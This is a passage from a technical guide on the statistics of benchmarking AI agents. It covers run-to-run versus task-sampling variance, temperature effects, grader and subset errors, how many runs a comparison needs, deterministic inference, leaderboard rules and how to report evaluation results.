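|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 0.30 | 0.63 |

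GPT-4o passed 6.6% of its attempts at level 3, and GPT-5 passed 44.2%. About 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between attempts at the same question.

A higher ICC can't show that an improvement in accuracy would carry over to new questions, though Mustahsan and colleagues treat it as a sign that the improvement is genuine. They compare two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. On 50 tasks, a single run of either agent has the same standard error for new tasks, 6.3 points, because B + V is the same. After very many runs, the standard error would fall to 5.1 points for the first agent and 3.4 for the second. The less consistent agent's success rate would be known more precisely, because more of its variance comes from noise that repetition can average out.

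The same paper gives the correct decomposition but recommends the pooled formula for confidence intervals. For GPT-5 on the 26 level 3 questions, the pooled formula would give a standard error of 1.2 points, while the decomposition gives about 7.8 points for new questions.

An ICC from a few runs can also be too high. GPT-4o's ICC at level 3 was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. The paper's estimate of B includes the run-to-run noise left in each question's average, which is largest with few attempts. Zhou and colleagues subtract this noise.

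### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Wang's main finding seems to contradict this. When he compared two models on the same questions, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model.

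The findings are compatible because a difference between two scores has its own variance. If each model does R runs on the same N tasks, it is

Var(difference) = (D + V₁/R + V₂/R) / N

where V₁ and V₂ are the models' within-task variances. D measures how much the gap between their chances of passing varies from task to task. If both models find the same tasks hard, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and leaves the difference nearly unchanged, so D is small. The run-to-run noise in the two scores doesn't cancel in this way.

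Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The first model passes 95% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% at hard ones, and the second passes 99% and 14%. On 100 tasks, the first model's score has an error of about 4.2 points from the choice of tasks and 2.6 points from run-to-run noise. The gap between the models is four points on every task, so D is zero and the choice of tasks adds nothing to the error of the difference. With one run of each model, that error is 3.7 points, nearly as large as the gap. Ten runs of each would reduce it to 1.2 points, small enough to tell which model is better.

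Repeating runs can therefore be very useful for ranking two similar models even when it does little to establish how good either one is. Wang suggests D is usually small because current models have similar designs and training data, so models of similar overall ability tend to succeed on the same questions. D may be larger for models that fail on different questions.

Wang found that run-to-run noise tended to be larger than the noise from the choice of questions at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues also compared models on the same problems, and could not tell most neighbouring pairs apart after five runs. They used a temperature of 0.3, close to the 0.2 at which Wang found that the choice of questions mattered more.

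### Temperature zero and normal use

On CRUXEval, the total noise in comparisons between models was similar at both temperatures, and only the split between the two sources changed. The identity B + V = μ(1 − μ) shows how this can happen for a single model. If lowering the temperature makes each answer more repeatable but leaves the average pass rate unchanged, V falls and B rises by the same amount. For example, a model that answers every question correctly 60% of the time might, at a lower temperature, always answer the same 60% of questions correctly and always get the rest wrong. Its runs would then agree perfectly, but the standard error of a single run's score as an estimate of performance on new questions would not change.

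Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average pass rate, and the runs then estimate the wrong pass rate for anyone who uses the model at another setting. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 to 15 points at temperature zero in the SWE-bench reruns, and small reasoning models can lose about as much without tools. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 61.7% of a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. Greedy decoding makes such models prone to getting stuck repeating themselves or running out of tokens before they answer.

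*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found differences of 12 to 18 points between greedy and sampled accuracy for another DeepSeek reasoning model. Greedy decoding also increased the spread between copies of the model trained with different seeds, from at most 1 point to between 2.7 and 9.6 points. For Qwen2.5-Math, a model that writes shorter solutions, average greedy and sampled accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points.

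Some models show little or no loss. *3DCodeBench* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and Pro write programs that generate 3D objects, and each model's output quality was indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used greedy decoding for reproducibility, and in two checks on 60 questions each, accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 was within seven points of the greedy result. An evaluator can't predict the size of the effect for a new agent without testing it at both settings.

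Providers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Rerunning tasks at temperature zero may therefore measure how well results repeat at a setting that few customers use.

### Errors that every run shares

An error that affects every run equally adds nothing to the spread. If a faulty grader accepts wrong answers on three of 50 tasks, every run will score up to six percentage points too high. A model that has memorised leaked solutions will pass the affected tasks every time, which makes it look capable and consistent. Zhou and colleagues chose the newest LeetCode problems to reduce this risk but didn't test for leaks. They also note that the website's hidden tests may accept some incorrect programs, but their variance formula doesn't include this error.

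Tight limits can have the opposite effect. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as a failure, so an agent that always needed three minutes for a question would fail it in all 64 attempts. Looser limits can raise the score, as in Anthropic's memory experiments. In *PhysDesignBench*, a GLM 5.3 Flash agent averaged 9.8% on 16 tasks with two hours and 40 trial evaluations per task, and 15.0% with four hours and 60 evaluations. Most of the gain came from two tasks, where the score rose from zero to about 37%. The agent ran only once under each budget, so chance may explain part of the difference, but repeating only the two-hour runs could not have shown what the larger budget might add.

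The scaffold also stays the same in every run, so the spread between runs does not show how much results vary with the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks to estimate how well leaderboard rankings would hold under different conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, which should hold whatever the scaffold, had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. They estimate that, with the few scaffolds tested so far, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

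The choice of judge model can affect ratings far more than random variation between repeated calls to the same judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined 141 chatbot responses from a safety benchmark, rated by three judge models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation between identical calls contributed less than 0.5%, so rerunning one judge many times would have measured one of the smallest sources of error.

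### The score of the subset

The average score on a subset is a poor estimate of the score on the full benchmark, however many times the agent runs. *cua-speedrun* tested this with nine models that had attempted all 295 of its OSWorld tasks. It compared each model's score on a subset with its score on the full set, using the same attempts for both, so none of the difference was run-to-run noise. Random subsets of 50 tasks, balanced by difficulty, missed the full score by 4.0 points on average, and unbalanced random subsets of 32 tasks missed it by about 6 points.

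Choosing the tasks more carefully can reduce the error. The researchers used the results of the other eight models to find 50 tasks with a similar pattern of scores to the full set, and the average error fell to 2.2 points. But the same method gave errors of 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 points with 51, so the result for 50 is probably partly due to luck.

These errors matter when an evaluator compares a rerun with a published score. Suppose an agent scored 76% in one run of a 500-task benchmark, then averaged 70% over two runs on 50 of those tasks chosen at random. With the variances from Su and colleagues' base configuration, the 70% has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate of the score on all 500 tasks, so the six-point gap is weak evidence that the original run was lucky. Comparing the new results with the agent's original results on the same 50 tasks would remove the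 error from the choice of subset.

### When the tasks are the whole target

An evaluator could fairly object that the benchmark's tasks aren't a random sample, and that the aim is to measure how the agent performs on exactly those tasks. In that case, run-to-run variation is the only source of sampling error, so B drops out and the variance of the average is V/(NR). For GPT-6 Astra's five standard OSWorld runs, the standard error is then about 0.6 points rather than 4.6.

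*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework for AI evaluations. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Each needs its own confidence interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

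Sometimes a model's performance on the benchmark's own tasks is all that matters. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are public, and important open problems that someone wants solved for their own sake. A regression test on a company's fixed list of jobs is similar. But most people who quote a benchmark score want to know how the model performs on tasks beyond the benchmark, and NIST notes that evaluators often want to make such broader claims.

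Treating the tasks as a random sample is also an approximation. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems available instead of drawing them at random from a defined population, and they acknowledge that their interval for new problems is an idealisation. If a benchmark's tasks are unlike the work people have in mind, the true error could be much larger than the formula gives. The narrow interval for a fixed set of tasks also does not account for faulty graders or the effect of a different temperature.

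GPT-6 Astra's five runs therefore support the claim that it completes about 87% of those 50 tasks in that set-up, give or take about one point. Applying the 87% figure to desktop tasks of that kind in general requires a margin of at least nine points.

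## Deciding what to do with the result and reporting it

After a probe, an evaluator can keep using single runs, repeat the full benchmark, fix the infrastructure, or serve the model deterministically. The choice depends on how many tasks flipped, why they flipped, and how small a score difference would matter.

### No flips

If no task flipped, the evaluator should first check that the agreement is real. A response cache, a shared seed or files left over from an earlier run can make runs match. If the agent passed or failed almost every task in the sample, the probe also shows little about tasks closer to the limit of the agent's ability.

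If these checks find no problem, single runs are good enough to detect all but small differences. A task that the agent solves with probability p has a 3p(1 − p) chance of flipping in three runs, so the within-task variance is a third of the flip rate. If three runs of 50 randomly chosen tasks show no flips, the flip rate on the whole benchmark is probably below 6%, and the variance is then below 0.02. A single run of a 500-task benchmark would then have a standard deviation of at most √(0.02/500), or about 0.6 points. If two agents both vary this little, a two-point gap between their single runs is unlikely to be run-to-run noise.

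### A few flips

Suppose an agent attempts 50 randomly chosen tasks from a 500-task benchmark three times and scores 62%, 66% and 64%. It passes 28 tasks every time, fails 13 every time, and gets mixed results on the other nine, a flip rate of 18%. The within-task variance is therefore 0.06, and a single run of the full benchmark would have a standard deviation of √(0.06/500), or 1.1 points. Because this estimate rests on only nine tasks, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 points.

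The evaluator should read the trajectories of the nine tasks, since a few flips can share one cause, such as a download that sometimes fails. If the agent made different choices in different runs, the next step depends on how far apart the agents being compared are. The difference between single runs of two such agents has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a lead of less than three points could easily be noise. Single runs are enough to compare agents ten points apart, but the evaluator should repeat the full benchmark to choose between agents two points apart.

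### Many flips

When runs disagree on a quarter or more of the tasks, the evaluator should suspect the infrastructure before the agent. The evaluator can start by sorting the failed attempts by how they ended: a crash, a timeout, an output limit, a refusal, or finished work that the grader rejected.

Faulty tasks are common even in well-known benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the new version fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some had resource limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Any of these faults can cause flips. For example, an agent might meet an unstated requirement by luck in one run and miss it in the next.

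If most flips involve crashes or timeouts, the evaluator should fix the infrastructure and then redo the probe. Repeating the full benchmark first would only measure the faults more precisely. Terminal-Bench reports that version 4.0, which has recalibrated resources and repaired tasks, produced fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors were refusals and attempts that exceeded the model's output limit.

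A faulty grader is cheaper to fix because the evaluator can regrade the saved work. The benchmark's version numbers show how much evaluators must redo after an update. A change to the first number means they must run the agents again, a change to the second means they only need to regrade, and a change to the third means they can reuse the old results.

If a sound grader rejected finished work in most of the failed attempts, the agent is probably borderline on many tasks. The evaluator should then repeat the full benchmark and publish the average, along with pass^k if users need the agent to succeed every time. Deterministic serving could make each borderline task always pass or always fail, but it would not make the agent more capable.

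### One run far from the rest

In the example above, the task results imply a standard deviation of 3.5 points for a run of 50 tasks. A fourth run that scored 50% would be 14 points below the average of the other three, too far for ordinary variation to explain.

The evaluator should look for missing results first. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, counts a missing result as zero by default. If seven containers failed to start on tasks that the agent would have passed, the score of a 50-task run would fall by 14 points. Conn's analysis of the DeepSWE benchmark instead left out the unusable attempts, which were 169 of 22,586. Neither rule suits every case. A container that never started provides no evidence about the agent's ability, but an attempt that ran out of memory because the agent started an enormous job may be a genuine failure.

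If the logs show a fault, the evaluator can repeat the affected attempts and report that they were repeated. Otherwise, the unusual run should stay in the results, because removing it would make the agent look more consistent than it was.

The evaluator should not rerun tasks just because the agent failed them. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* lists rerunning failed tasks among the reasons to combine several batches of attempts in one submission. Rerunning a task is reasonable after a crash. But if an agent passes each task half the time and the evaluator replaces every failure with a second attempt, the agent's score will rise from 50% to 75% on average.

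### A pilot that justified single runs

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* used a small pilot of repeated runs to justify running everything else once. In one task, models read the abstracts of biomedical articles and predicted whether experts had recommended each article. In the other, they used the abstracts to predict the rating, from 1 to 3, that an expert had given. The pilot ran eight models with four kinds of prompt, ten times each, on fixed sets of 100 articles per task. All the models ran at temperature zero.

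The average agreement between runs was 0.885 for recommendations and 0.760 for ratings. These figures are values of Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Jarmak gives an example with two graders who agree on 90% of items. Both pass nearly everything, so they would agree on 82% by chance, and κ is only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

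Rearranging the formula gives the pairwise disagreement, (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ). With two possible answers, Pₑ is at least one half, so a κ of 0.885 means that two runs gave different recommendations for at most about 6% of articles. (The individual values in the paper's table average 0.86, which would raise this limit to 7%.) With three possible ratings, a κ of 0.760 means that at most 16% of ratings differed.

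This is good evidence that a single run gives a fairly repeatable accuracy score on the full test sets, which contain 1,907 and 3,000 articles. Disagreement of 7% and 16% would give standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5 points. These are small enough to compare most of the models, but too large to separate GPT-5's scores of 71.5% and 71.9% with two different ways of choosing examples.

The averages hide large differences between models. With no examples in the prompt, DeepSeek V3.1 had a κ of 0.26 for ratings, so two of its runs could have differed on nearly half the articles. The paper also ran each fine-tuned model only once, though the pilot hadn't included any of them. Rerunning a fine-tuned model would not show how much its accuracy depends on chance during training.

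High agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings had a κ of 1 with two kinds of prompt, but their accuracy was 31% and 28%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

The paper's other argument for single runs is that taking the majority answer from ten runs raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. That is a good reason not to use majority voting, but it doesn't show that each single run is close to the average. In one configuration, GPT-5 scored 73% by majority vote and 67% in a single run on the same 100 articles.

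The pilot offers little support for running agents once, because each of its items needed only one short reply.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs to detect a given difference on SWE-bench Verified. Their table gives these numbers for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments.

| True difference | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
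|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. They come from the formula

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

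δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives n = 2 × 7.84 × σ²/δ². With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs. Halving the difference to one point quadruples n to 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs. The one-task study's approximation, 16s²/g², is the same formula with 2 × 7.84 rounded up to 16.

An 80% chance of detection still means missing one real difference in five. Raising the chance to 95% increases the nine runs to 15.

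The smallest entries in the table need care because the formula assumes the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who plans only one or two runs should estimate σ from an earlier probe's task results.

Using a subset doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to detect a given difference. On 50 tasks instead of 500, the same agents' scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take 89 runs per agent. That is 4,450 attempts, almost as many as in nine runs of all 500 tasks. The subset would also cover far fewer kinds of problem.

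Bjarnason and colleagues measured σ by rerunning the same 500 tasks, so σ includes only run-to-run variation. Nine runs of each agent can therefore show which one does better on those 500 tasks, but not whether it would also do better on other software problems.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output at temperature zero as a bug that engineers can fix. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that fixing it would often make evaluations worse. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, so they think a test that produces only one gives a misleading picture of the model.

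Researchers have reported that models which looked reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording or order changed. They also found that some abilities that emerged in larger models appeared with random sampling but not with greedy decoding. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning became less accurate when every attempt followed the same line. Rare harmful replies appeared only when the researchers sampled many outputs and varied the prompts.

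In the Django task described earlier, two runs diverged at a point where two tokens were almost equally likely, and only one run passed. A deterministic server would have repeated one of those paths every time. The evaluator would have seen the task always pass or always fail, with no sign that a tiny numerical change could reverse the result.

However, much of the criticism applies to greedy decoding and to testing only one prompt, not to deterministic serving. With SGLang's seeded sampling, an evaluator could run an agent with 20 different seeds to see how often it succeeds, then replay any of those attempts exactly. Evaluators can also test reworded prompts under deterministic serving.

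Joshi and colleagues want the frequencies of different outputs to stay stable, with variation that reflects the model's own uncertainty "rather than uncontrolled numeric noise" from batching and rounding. Batch effects change the output mainly when the model's top choices are nearly tied, so a few reruns at temperature zero are a poor substitute for sampling at the temperature customers use.

Both sides agree that exact repeats are useful for some purposes. Joshi and colleagues call them "extremely valuable" for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. A developer who can replay a failed attempt exactly can change one line of the scaffold and know that any new behaviour comes from that change. An auditor with the same hardware and software can check that a published trajectory came from the stated model.

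An evaluator can serve the model deterministically to investigate why a task's result changed between runs, and use several independent runs with the normal settings to measure the score. If the model runs on a company's service, saved trajectories are the closest substitute for an exact replay.

### What leaderboards require

As of June 2026, Harbor accepted a Terminal-Bench 2.1 submission only if it had at least five attempts per task and no custom time or resource limits. Software checked these conditions, a language model then analysed the trajectories, and administrators reviewed the submission before publishing it.

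The rule is less clear for newer versions of Terminal-Bench. In late November 2026, the instructions for version 4.1 included a command with five attempts per task but no minimum number of attempts for the leaderboard.

DeepSWE, the coding benchmark that Conn analysed, runs every task four times for each combination of model and reasoning effort. Its developers do this for their own results but don't require it for outside submissions. SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, lists high variance between runs as one of the problems with existing SWE-bench results.

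Repeated attempts make a leaderboard's averages steadier, but readers can still misinterpret the margins beside them. On its Terminal-Bench 4.0 page, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ± 3.1 on 66 tasks and says the margin reflects run-to-run variance, but it does not say whether 3.1 is a standard deviation or half the width of a 95% interval.

Either way, the margin of error is too narrow for a claim about other, similar tasks. If each task had five attempts, both readings imply a standard error of about five points for such a claim, or a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points. The three-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 61.8%, is within the run-to-run noise even on the same 66 tasks.

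### Reporting the result

Readers need the following details to interpret a probe:

- how many tasks the evaluator ran, how many the full benchmark has, and how the evaluator chose them
- the number of runs, their dates, and whether the provider applied the requested temperature
- the versions of the model, scaffold and grader, and the time and memory limits
- the score of every run, and how many tasks always passed, never passed or flipped
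- the pairwise disagreement, and the standard deviation it implies for one run of the full benchmark
- how many attempts crashed or timed out, and how they counted towards the score
- any attempts that the evaluator repeated or left out, and why
- a separate interval for performance on similar tasks, if the evaluator makes a claim about them

Publishing the full grid of passes and fails takes little space and lets readers calculate most of these figures themselves. The evaluator should also name the measure exactly. SWE-rebench warns that teams may report pass@N as pass@1.

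For the earlier example of 50 tasks and three runs, a correct summary would be:

> In three runs of the same 50 randomly chosen tasks with the same set-up, nine tasks passed in some runs and failed in others, which implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the full 500-task benchmark.

This sentence would be wrong:

> The agent scores 64% ± 2% on the benchmark.

The 2% is the standard deviation of the three scores, 62%, 66% and 64%, but most readers would take it as the uncertainty about the agent's performance. The pass rates of the 50 tasks have a variance of 0.194, so the standard error for similar tasks is √(0.194/50), or 6.2 points. It would be accurate to report that the agent passed 64% of its attempts, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 76% for similar tasks.
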